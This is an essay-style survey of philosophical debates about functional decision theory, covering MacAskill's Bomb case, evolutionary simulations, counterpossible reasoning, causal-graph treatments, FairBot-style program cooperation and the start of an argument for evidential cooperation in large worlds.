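MacAskill does not specify what the predictor showed the simulation, and FDT's recommendation depends on it. Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. It would have taken Left, whatever the real agent would do on seeing a bomb. A real agent who sees a bomb is then facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes, and their response did not affect the prediction. A commenter who works through this version concludes that updateless decision theory recommends Right, so the objection no longer applies.

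If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the prediction does depend on how the agent responds to one. Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, argues that the person looking at the bomb is then almost certainly the simulation and should go Left. He is right about the probability if the person will take Left, because the simulation then always sees a bomb, while the real agent sees one only when the predictor errs. If the person will take Right, the simulation and the real agent each see a bomb once, so the person is equally likely to be either.

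But a selfish person might still take Right. If they are the simulation, it will end when they choose, so their choice won't matter to them. If they are real, Left will kill them. The commenter who described the empty-box version points out that updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in the history is "me". An agent who follows it must care about its copies. The commenter thinks this could be a reasonable way to design an AI but is a real problem for a theory meant for humans, who do seem to be selfish in this way.

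The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) rejects Armstrong's kind of reply in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. One can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so that anyone who is conscious knows they are not the simulation. A predictor might not even need a simulation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a cleaner version, in which the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and taking Right means spending a few hours cleaning up glitter. FDT still recommends Left, so it cannot be defended by objecting that the original story was incomplete.

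Bentham's Bulldog adds a case that does not depend on a rare prediction error. A predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep and works out which of them would, thirty years after waking, painfully cut off their own leg for no benefit. The predictor wakes only those who would do it, and is right 99.9% of the time. FDT recommends cutting off the leg. In Bomb, almost no follower of FDT ever has to burn, but here nearly every follower wakes up and has to cut off a leg. The comparison with an unlucky gambler helps neither the critics nor FDT here, because people who would cut off the leg have usually been woken as a result.

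This makes the case much more like Parfit's hitchhiker, but without a driver. The hitchhiker owes the money to someone who saved their life, while cutting off a leg repays nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares suspected that many people who would pay the driver were responding to the betrayal involved in not paying. If someone would pay the driver but keep the leg, that gives some support to this suspicion. It also suggests that the hitchhiker case is poor evidence for FDT, because the intuition in favour of paying may have little to do with predictions.

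*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) defends taking Left by comparing Bomb with ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay wastes the criminal's effort and attracts the police, so the criminal first predicts how the company will respond. Criminals will almost never attack a company that always refuses, but the company will lose its data if a criminal misjudges it. The post concludes that "critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and that the word "rational" does not determine who is right.

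The comparison makes the policy look sensible, but it does not show that a company should refuse to pay once its data are gone and nobody will ever learn what it did. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether to carry out a threat after it has failed to deter anyone, as the post acknowledges. MacAskill's principle is too strong for anyone who would pay the driver to accept, and his story has gaps, though they are easy to fill. Neither point undermines his verdict on the case. FDT does recommend a certain and avoidable death to someone who knows all the relevant facts, and its defenders have to accept this as a consequence of judging by policy.

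### Whether followers of FDT get more

Yudkowsky and Soares think the best test of a decision theory is the utility that agents achieve. They remark that parents would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide the correct theory of rationality from her in case it made her worse off. MacAskill finds several different measures of success in passages from their paper.

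Among agents who face the same situation, those who follow CDT do better in every case so far in which the agent already knows the facts. A victim of blackmail who pays $1 is better off than one who accepts ruin, and someone looking at two full boxes leaves with more by taking both. Schwarz thinks the fairest test is how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about. He concedes that he cannot prove this to a supporter of FDT.

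Another measure is success over a lifetime, which includes how an agent's dispositions affect the situations the agent faces. Schwarz describes it as the perspective of an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well. Followers of FDT face fewer blackmail threats, so the engineer might well choose FDT. But the choice depends on the environment. MacAskill imagines a world that burns followers of FDT at the stake. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

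The engineer could also get similar behaviour from a CDT agent by giving it different goals. If each prisoner in the twin prisoner's dilemma cares as much about the other's sentence as about their own, each wants to minimise the total. In Schwarz's version, if the other prisoner stays silent, the total is two years for silence and ten for confessing. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. CDT therefore recommends silence unless the prisoner is certain that the other will confess. Similarly, an agent with enough pride would follow CDT and still expose a blackmailer whatever the consequences, which would deter blackmailers. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that such situations practically never arise. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives with FDT, but argues that evolution or an engineer could favour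 cooperation and defiance without favouring FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares exclude the world that burns followers of FDT by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, a defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. FDT has the advantage only if "depends" means what FDT takes it to mean. Each side can therefore accuse the others of measuring success in a way that assumes their own theory.

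The disagreement extends to MacAskill's example of his daughter. He writes that if she might have the gene from the smoking lesion case, he would hope that she followed EDT. A commenter objects that she either has the gene or does not, so following EDT would not help her. MacAskill treats her decision theory as evidence about her health, while the commenter asks what would improve her health.

Demski denies that the three theories are in the same position. Given a choice of procedure for later problems, followers of CDT and EDT would often choose FDT over their own theory, while followers of FDT would keep theirs. This difference is real and does not depend on FDT's own standard of success. But it shows only that CDT can recommend adopting another procedure. Parfit had already argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, so a defender of CDT can accept the result without changing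 their view of which act is rational.

MacAskill draws a related distinction between a standard for success and a procedure for achieving it. In chess the standard is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules such as "don't get your queen out too early" than by thinking only about checkmate. Philosophers normally offer CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as looking for the best procedure and then approving whatever acts it produces. He doubts that the best procedure for a human would be CDT, EDT or FDT, because nobody has time for the calculations. Demski answers that one can evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input without assuming that anyone could run the whole theory.

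Work on plans also uses this distinction. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes how some arguments for sticking to a plan first separate evaluating acts from evaluating ways of deliberating. They then defend acting on a beneficial way of deliberating even when doing so goes against one's present preferences. FDT needs an argument of this kind, which higher average earnings do not provide.

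### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to settle the question by simulation. Agents play a game repeatedly, and those who earn more are more likely to reproduce. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduces, 1% dies, and 0.1% mutates to a random type.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. One third of the agents always defect, as CDT recommends, one third always cooperate, and one third follow FDT. Each agent receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. Followers of FDT cooperate only if the signal indicates another follower of FDT. From Topper's figures, the expected payoffs in the first generation are:

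| Agent | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against a follower of FDT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Defector (CDT) | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Followers of FDT do slightly worse than defectors against the other two types, because a false signal sometimes leads them to cooperate. But they gain more than they lose when they meet each other, and in the simulation they came to dominate the population. If the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and spread no faster than followers of CDT, but an accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to take over.

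Topper also started a population with about nine defectors for every follower of FDT, and FDT still won. Topper concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion. But followers of FDT began cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then they had defected like everyone else, so random mutation rather than better play must have made the groups about equal. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

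The result came faster in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where FDT quickly took over even in a population that began with no followers of FDT. The prizes were 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time, so one-boxers receive 9,910 on average and two-boxers 1,100. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly came to dominate in three of six runs. Two-boxing can be the better policy if the predictor is not accurate enough, and FDT then recommends it too.

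In the last game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two thirds of the average. The population starts with equal numbers of random guessers, followers of CDT and followers of FDT. Topper has the FDT group guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and the CDT group guess 23.68. Followers of FDT eventually make up about 78% of the population and followers of CDT 22%. The CDT group loses because Topper programmed its members to leave other followers of CDT out of their estimate, reasoning that they regard those guesses as independent of their own. But followers of CDT can still form accurate beliefs about what others like them will do. If both groups included everyone in their estimates, both would guess 20 and do equally well. Topper acknowledges that the model of CDT is "rather shallow".

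Topper builds the relation that FDT posits into the other two games. Followers of FDT who receive the same signal always make the same choice, and the predictor responds to what an agent would do on seeing two full boxes, so the payoffs follow by arithmetic. Topper's agents also have fixed, selfish goals, so the simulation cannot test Schwarz's suggestion that CDT agents who care about others would do as well. Above all, agents reproduce according to their average success over many rounds, and Schwarz had already granted that FDT has an advantage on that measure. A simulation of Bomb would favour agents who take Left for the same reason, but MacAskill would still say that the rare agent who sees the bomb should take Right.

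### Two compromises and counterfactual mugging

MacAskill himself proposes judging acts and dispositions separately. Under what he calls global expected utility theory, the right act, character or set of rules is the one that maximises expected utility. Combined with CDT, this implies that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, although it may be best to be a person who cooperates if the dilemmas recur or if others can tell what sort of person one is. MacAskill does not call this rational irrationality, because he applies the two terms to different things, calling the act of cooperating irrational and the disposition that produces it rational.

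Demski complains that this view only clarifies the gap between acts and procedures. Defenders of FDT think there should be no gap, and that the best procedure should recommend the best acts.

The compromise gives only limited support to paying in counterfactual mugging, because global CDT can approve of people who cannot help paying but never recommends paying to anyone who has a choice. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950, so it is the right disposition to have. After the coin lands tails, paying Omega loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so refusing is the right act under global CDT. Omega will not return, so the disposition is now worth −$100 as well, and global CDT would recommend dropping it if the agent could.

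In Nesov's version the agent also has no warning of the offer, so a useful disposition would have to be more general, such as a habit of honouring bets one would have accepted. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that global CDT will fail in situations that no existing disposition covers.

That post's alternative is "commitment theory", under which people should make a single, general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would still determine which acts are rational, and commitment theory would determine when to bind one's future self to act irrationally. A person who has made the commitment pays Omega, because a commitment to pay looked good before the toss, and takes Left in Bomb. The post acknowledges that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment in the face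 of death.

That question affects what the agent can infer from seeing the bomb. In the comments, a reader proposes a different ending, in which the agent takes the bomb as a sign that their commitment was never firm enough. The predictor's low error rate supports this interpretation. Suppose the agent initially had only a one-in-a-million chance of losing their nerve and not taking Left. If they see a bomb, a predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ cases is still about 10¹⁸ times more likely to have foreseen the loss of nerve than to have made a mistake. Nearly everyone who made the commitment and then saw a bomb would therefore be about to break it.

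In counterfactual mugging, the argument for making the commitment supports only part of it. Someone who commits today can expect to gain from tosses whose results they do not yet know, provided that Omega will take the commitment into account in its prediction. They gain nothing by extending the commitment to a toss they already know they have lost, but a promise to do whatever it *would have been* good to commit to covers that toss too. An agent who first hears of commitment theory after the coin has landed tails has no self-interested reason to adopt that part of it, whereas under updateless decision theory they should pay regardless.

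| View | Verdict on paying after tails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Paying loses $100 |
| Global CDT | Refuse, though it was good to be disposed to pay | It judges the act and the disposition separately |
| Commitment theory | Pay, if already committed | A commitment to pay looked good before the toss |
| UDT and FDT | Pay | The policy of paying has the highest expected utility by the prior |

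Wei Dai objected to the compromise in the comments on the commitment proposal. Dai thinks that what "rational" means matters more than making the recommendations palatable, and does not want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational. Dai also thinks a simpler account, on which people should always do what is rational, might still be possible. The post's author replied that rationality could have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments, and agreed that the LessWrong view was closer to the truth. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces the series containing the proposal, presents commitment theory as a starting point and maintains that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments.

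## Supposing that an algorithm gave a different output

The argument about Bomb assumes that FDT gives definite advice, which some critics deny. An agent who follows FDT compares its options by supposing that its decision function returned each one in turn, but a mathematical function has only one output for a given input. If the function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, saying that it returns "two boxes" is false in the same way as saying that 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no possible world contains such an output. Their version of FDT therefore relies on counterpossibles whenever an agent has more than one option.

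The usual theories of conditionals don't help here. On the accounts of Stalnaker and Lewis, counterpossibles, which are conditionals that suppose something impossible, are automatically true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives the example of Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. On these accounts, it is true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, people would have been surprised, and also true that sick children in Afghanistan would have recovered. Philosophers who accept this result are called vacuists. Their opponents hold that some counterpossibles are false, as FDT requires.

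Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that may be impossible. But those mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent can be almost certain that it will take one box and must still work out what would happen if its function returned "two boxes".

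The problem is easiest to see with an imperfect copy. Two computer programs play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A programmer made the second program by copying the first and changing a few lines. The two programs have made the same choice in 90% of earlier problems.

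The first program earns $1,000 more by defecting whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends defecting. If the record of agreement is the program's only evidence, EDT recommends cooperating, because the expected value of cooperating is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and that of defecting is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

FDT instead uses k, the probability that the copy's output would change to match if the first program's function returned something else. Cooperating then gains k × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so FDT recommends it if k is above 0.1%. This threshold is low only because the prizes are so unequal. With the prison sentences in the earlier version of the dilemma, it lies between 20% and 43%, depending on how likely the copy is to stay silent anyway. The value of k cannot be inferred from the record of agreement, since two programs may agree often just because most problems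 have an obvious answer.

### Schwarz's worries about impossible suppositions

Mathematicians sometimes suppose a falsehood, usually to refute it. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that in such proofs they accept whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd. He thinks FDT is doomed if agents are meant to suppose things this way, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An agent who supposed that FDT recommended two boxes would have to accept that the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars and a round square.

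MacAskill has a similar worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that the closest world in which a sum comes out differently has different laws of nature and no atoms or electrons. He expects that such a world would contain nothing of value, whichever box the agent takes.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would still obey the laws of probability after the supposition. The agent should presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, or it could not calculate anything. But some of those arithmetical facts entail that the function returns its actual output, and the agent is supposing that it returns a different one. The agent would then be certain of the premises but reject what follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler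 constraints on preferences and beliefs, also covers FDT. But Joyce's proof assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when it supposes something.

Even if agents could make the supposition coherently, they would need to know what else to change. Suppose that FDT actually recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT recommends A in the first problem may still assume that it recommends B′ in the second. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The imperfect copy raises the same difficulty, because its changed lines mean that it computes a different function, and the FDT formula does not determine whether to hold that function's output fixed.

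### Predictions, correlations and the same algorithm

The predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to simulate the agent. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. It could also use the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. Its predictions only have to be slightly better than chance. Since the predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, FDT seems to treat the prediction as only correlated with the agent's choice, and so to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

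Demski suggested to him that defenders of FDT could accept this. Levinstein and Soares accept it for a predictor who looks only at eye colour. The answer is consistent, but it weakens the argument from wealth. If the predictor used nationality, one-boxers would still be richer on average, but FDT would recommend taking both boxes.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a prediction and a correlation. Suppose a physical process, like the smoking lesion, both makes people inclined to take one box and puts the money in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the process affects the money only through another agent, who inspects the process, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer, and fills the box. MacAskill presumes that defenders of FDT would now want to recommend taking one box. But the other agent might barely understand what it is doing, or the process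 itself might become more complicated and agent-like in small steps. At some point, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

EDT also switches from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so a reversal is not a problem in itself. But in EDT the value of one-boxing rises gradually towards that point. FDT could work the same way if subjunctive dependence came in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without removing it, but they do not explain how to measure the dependence.

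MacAskill's last objection concerns what it means to run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that is like an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the sign means the same abroad, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. If a minus sign abroad means "positive", the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes here and that the rest is interpretation. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and so what the agent should do, would then depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read the symbols.

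A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay replies that the philosopher David Chalmers has an account of when a physical system implements a computation, and that the two calculators plausibly run the same algorithm with different labels. MacAskill had anticipated this kind of reply. Most accounts of implementation match physical states to computational states, and they can be matched in many ways, so a single system usually runs many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

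Whether two players run the same algorithm can even depend on what they choose. Bentham's Bulldog imagines playing a prisoner's dilemma against someone who is psychologically identical up to the moment of choice and who in fact defects. Since the opponent defects, defecting is better. But if both defect, they seem to be running the same algorithm, which is a reason to cooperate. Yet a player who cooperates turns out to be running a different algorithm from the opponent.

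*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* does not define sameness in the abstract and ignores counterpossibles. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a LessWrong post, treats sameness and counterpossibles as separate problems. An agent with only a theory of counterpossibles would follow what the post calls "Self-FDT" and reliably cooperate only with copies that have identical source code. To cooperate reliably with imperfect copies, it would also need a theory of how similar two algorithms have to be to count as the same.

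### Replacing supposition with correlation

An agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking how much it would expect to get if it *learned* that its algorithm returns "cooperate". For the imperfect copy, this gives the same figures as EDT, $900,000 and $101,000, and the agent doesn't need to decide whether the programs share an algorithm.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that this repair turns FDT into updateless EDT, which recommends whatever would have been the best news from the start. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor checks only for the gene. Learning that one's algorithm returns "one box" is evidence of not having the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box, while FDT is supposed to recommend taking both. The same reasoning would lead an agent to give up smoking in the smoking lesion case, which Yudkowsky and Soares criticize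 EDT for recommending.

One might count only the evidence that one algorithm's output gives about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it is not an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog answers with another version of the case, in which the lesion is harmless but an algorithm checks for it and, on finding it, damages the person's health and makes them more likely to smoke. Abstaining is now evidence about an algorithm's output, so the revised theory again recommends abstaining. According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make the same jokes, but is not simply a measure of how often their choices agree. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that any such measure exists.

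This is a serious objection to FDT as a distinct theory, but less so to the advice its supporters care about most. Updateless EDT also recommends taking one box in the ordinary and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a twin. It recommends against paying in XOR Blackmail because, before the letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites and only costs money. The main advice lost is FDT's recommendation to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which the tickle defence may recover.

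### Kocurek's reply

The philosopher Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents do not need impossible suppositions to follow FDT. Kocurek favours CDT himself but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. He writes its formula as:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s ∥ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) · V(a, s)

Here Δ is the decision situation, s is a state of the world, and V is the utility of doing a in that state. The agent's decision algorithm, δ, assigns a value to each option x. The double stroke stands for causal supposition, as in CDT, and the agent supposes that its algorithm ranks a highest.

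Whether δ could have given a different output depends on how one reads "δ". Yudkowsky and Soares use it as a name for the particular function that the agent actually uses, which could not have ranked the options differently. Kocurek suggests reading it as a description, "whatever algorithm the agent uses", which picks out different functions in different possible worlds. There are eight planets, and the number of planets might have been nine, although the number eight could not have been. Similarly, an agent might have used a different algorithm, so what "my algorithm" recommends is contingent. Schwarz had made a similar suggestion, that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" in the problem at hand. Kocurek thinks that FDT still recommends one-boxing, smoking in the lesion case and staying in Damascus when δ is read as a description.

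Kocurek also thinks the description suits most people better, because they do not know which algorithm they use. The two readings come to the same thing, given some modest further assumptions, only for agents who satisfy a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. With δ̂ for the description and δ for the name, the condition is:

P(δ̂ = δ ∥ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ∥ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1

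In words, the agent is certain that it would still be using the same function even if that function had recommended something else. Someone might become certain of this after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a decision theorist might be convinced enough of a theory to be sure of following it whatever it recommended. Kocurek's main example is an artificial agent that can read its own source code. The problem therefore remains for the kind of agent that FDT was originally developed for.

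Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant close to Kocurek's reading, in which an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They rejected it because a predictor predicts the function the agent actually uses. The agent would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function behaved like another one, which brings back the impossible supposition. Kocurek's reading can avoid this if the predictor examined the agent, because if the agent had had a different algorithm, the predictor would have seen that algorithm instead.

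The reply works less well for copies. If the first program had used a different algorithm, what the copy would have done depends on when the difference arose. Writing the original differently before copying it would have changed both programs, but altering it afterwards would have left even an exact copy unchanged. If two identical programs have no common origin, there is no earlier point at which a single change would have affected both. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted the dependence to hold even between calculators that humans and aliens had built separately. Agents who adopt the contingent reading may therefore have to give up some of the cooperation that made FDT attractive.

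On the forums, Chris_Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) had proposed a way to keep it. One imagines a function f′ that is similar to f but really does give the different output, rather than supposing that f itself does. One then puts f′ in place of f in every process linked to the agent's decision. An exact copy then changes along with the agent. Whether the imperfect copy changes depends on whether it counts as linked, and Chris_Leong leaves open in what respects f′ must resemble f.

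For agents who do satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, Kocurek answers Schwarz's worry about probabilities by distinguishing two uses of words like "not". A theorist who states the laws of probability uses "not" in the classical sense, but the agent whose beliefs are being described may use it differently. If the agent supposes that A and not-A are both true, the theorist can give that supposition a probability of 1 in the agent's sense of "not" and 0 in the classical sense, so the agent's credences still obey the laws of probability as the theorist states them. On this approach, an agent who supposes something impossible considers other interpretations of the words used to state it, together with worlds where the statement is true under those interpretations.

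This answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't determine which interpretations to consider. If one reinterprets the first program's function so that it returns "cooperate", one can either reinterpret the copy's function to match or leave it as it is. Kocurek acknowledges that the choice depends on context and that the problem "lingers". He suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which way of supposing works best for them, but he would prefer an account of what they ought to believe.

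Huang and Wen's logic has a similar limit. They distinguish worlds that break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic from worlds where logic itself fails. For instance, one could suppose that gold had atomic number 50, reason classically about it, and conclude that it would still be a metal. An impossible supposition therefore doesn't automatically imply every false conclusion, which avoids the problem Schwarz illustrates with the round square. But the logic takes as given a function that selects the relevant worlds for each supposition, and an FDT agent would need to know whether the copy cooperates in those worlds.

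### Intervening on the decision rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put FDT into a more standard framework. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable attached to it, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, D̃, and an accurate predictor's forecast depends on this rule. With U for utility, an FDT agent maximises:

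E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

Intervening on the rule also changes the prediction. A CDT agent instead intervenes on D, which cuts D's link to the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. As in the 2017 formula, an FDT agent does not condition on what it has observed.

A further difference appears only in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the twins run the same source code, which a computer compiles into a decision rule for each. Physically, one could change the compiled rule in one machine without touching the other. On the "logical" view of causation that MacDermott and colleagues attribute to FDT, intervening on the rule means changing how that source code compiles everywhere, so the graph has an arrow from one twin's rule to the other's. The framework allows six theories, depending on whether an agent conditions, intervenes physically or intervenes logically, and on whether it updates:

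| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Only the last column requires the logical arrow. An updateless version of CDT gives FDT's answers in both versions of Newcomb's problem without supposing anything impossible, because an agent's rule can physically influence a predictor who studies it.

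MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an "epistemic problem". They cannot say, even in principle, how an agent could discover what would happen if its source code compiled differently everywhere, and they think this would take something like a formal theory of logical causation. A CDT agent, by contrast, could in principle learn what it needs from a randomised trial that assigns acts to similar agents, or decision rules in the case of updateless CDT. For the imperfect copy, one can draw an arrow from the first program's rule to the copy's, but they know of no experiment that would show how strong the arrow should be. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only observed frequencies and seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

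Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, avoids logical causation by treating the theory that a person follows as an ordinary variable with causes and effects. He asks which decision theory would make people best off if a policy-maker could change the one they follow, perhaps through education. In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, switching people from EDT to CDT makes them better off if it raises the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing by less than 0.1 percentage points, and worse off if it raises that chance by more. A predictor who uses only age, sex or education would make the same forecast after the switch, so the switch would make people better off. A predictor who watches eye movements or brain activity might notice the change.

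This handles both MacAskill's example of the Scots and his sharp jumps, because the advantage of one-boxing grows steadily with Δ. But Sjölander's measure ranks policies for a population, so a two-boxer can accept the ranking and still take both boxes once the money is in place. His models also assume that agents act independently of each other, so they do not yet cover a prisoner's dilemma.

Programs that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. *CliqueBot*, an example in *Math for AI safety* (2026), cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, so it defects against a copy that differs by a single character. *FairBot* cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove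 that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists.

An imperfect copy of FairBot passes this test as long as the changed lines don't change how it decides. Neither program has to suppose that a function returned something it does not return, and neither needs a measure of similarity. Kocurek's problem remains for agents that know their own code, and those agents can use this method if they can also read their opponent's code. But FairBot follows a fixed rule and does not compare its options. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates too and passes up $1,000, whereas an FDT agent would see that its choice affects only its own payoff and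 would defect.

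## The argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal for cooperating with agents one cannot observe at all, unlike FairBot, which can cooperate safely because it reads its opponent's code. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that people who care about what happens in unreachable parts of the universe should take into account the values of agents who live there, because doing so makes it more likely that those agents do the same in return. He wrote the paper for the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk.

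### Hofstadter's superrationality

The core of the argument comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about it in *Scientific American* in 1983. In Oesterheld's version, a game master writes to 20 people who cannot communicate and who each care only about their own money. A participant who replies "C" gives each of the other 19 people $2, while one who replies "D" gets $5. Replying "D" always earns a participant $5 more, but everyone gets $38 if all reply "C" and only $5 if all reply "D". The game master also tells the participants that they were chosen because they think alike about strange problems like this.

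Hofstadter argued that if reasoning leads one participant to "C", it will lead the others to "C" too. He compared this to arithmetic, where schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choose the answer. He called the idea superrationality, with "super" meaning inclusive, as in "superorganism".

When Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Some of the six who cooperated had other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. One of the defectors did assume that everyone thought as he did. He estimated that a third of them would cooperate, and defected because that paid more. He used the similarity to predict the others' choices but treated those choices as fixed, as CDT recommends.

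Other experiments weakly suggest that people reason superrationally without saying so. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment that Oesterheld cites, 97% of participants defected when told that the other player had defected, and 84% when told that the other player had cooperated. When told nothing about the other player's choice, only 63% defected. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the other player's has a reason to cooperate only in the last case. But the usual explanation is that the participants were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong superrational intuitions.

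Lawrence Davis (1977) and Terence Horgan (1981) published the basic argument before Hofstadter. Oesterheld considers the treatment in Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) the fullest. Yudkowsky and Soares also used Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Drescher discussed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in the same book but did not connect it to the argument. Nick Bostrom and Paul Almond had suggested particular uses of the connection in passing. Oesterheld, who came up with the idea after a conversation with Gloor, was the first to develop it at length.

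### The premises and their support

The argument has four premises:

1. The universe is so large that it contains a vast number of agents whom we can never reach.
2. Many of them reason about decisions much as we do but value different things.
3. Our choosing to compromise with their values is evidence that they choose to compromise with ours.
4. If everyone compromises, everyone does better by their own values than if everyone pursues those values alone.

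Under a decision theory that takes the third premise into account, we should compromise even if we care only about our own values.

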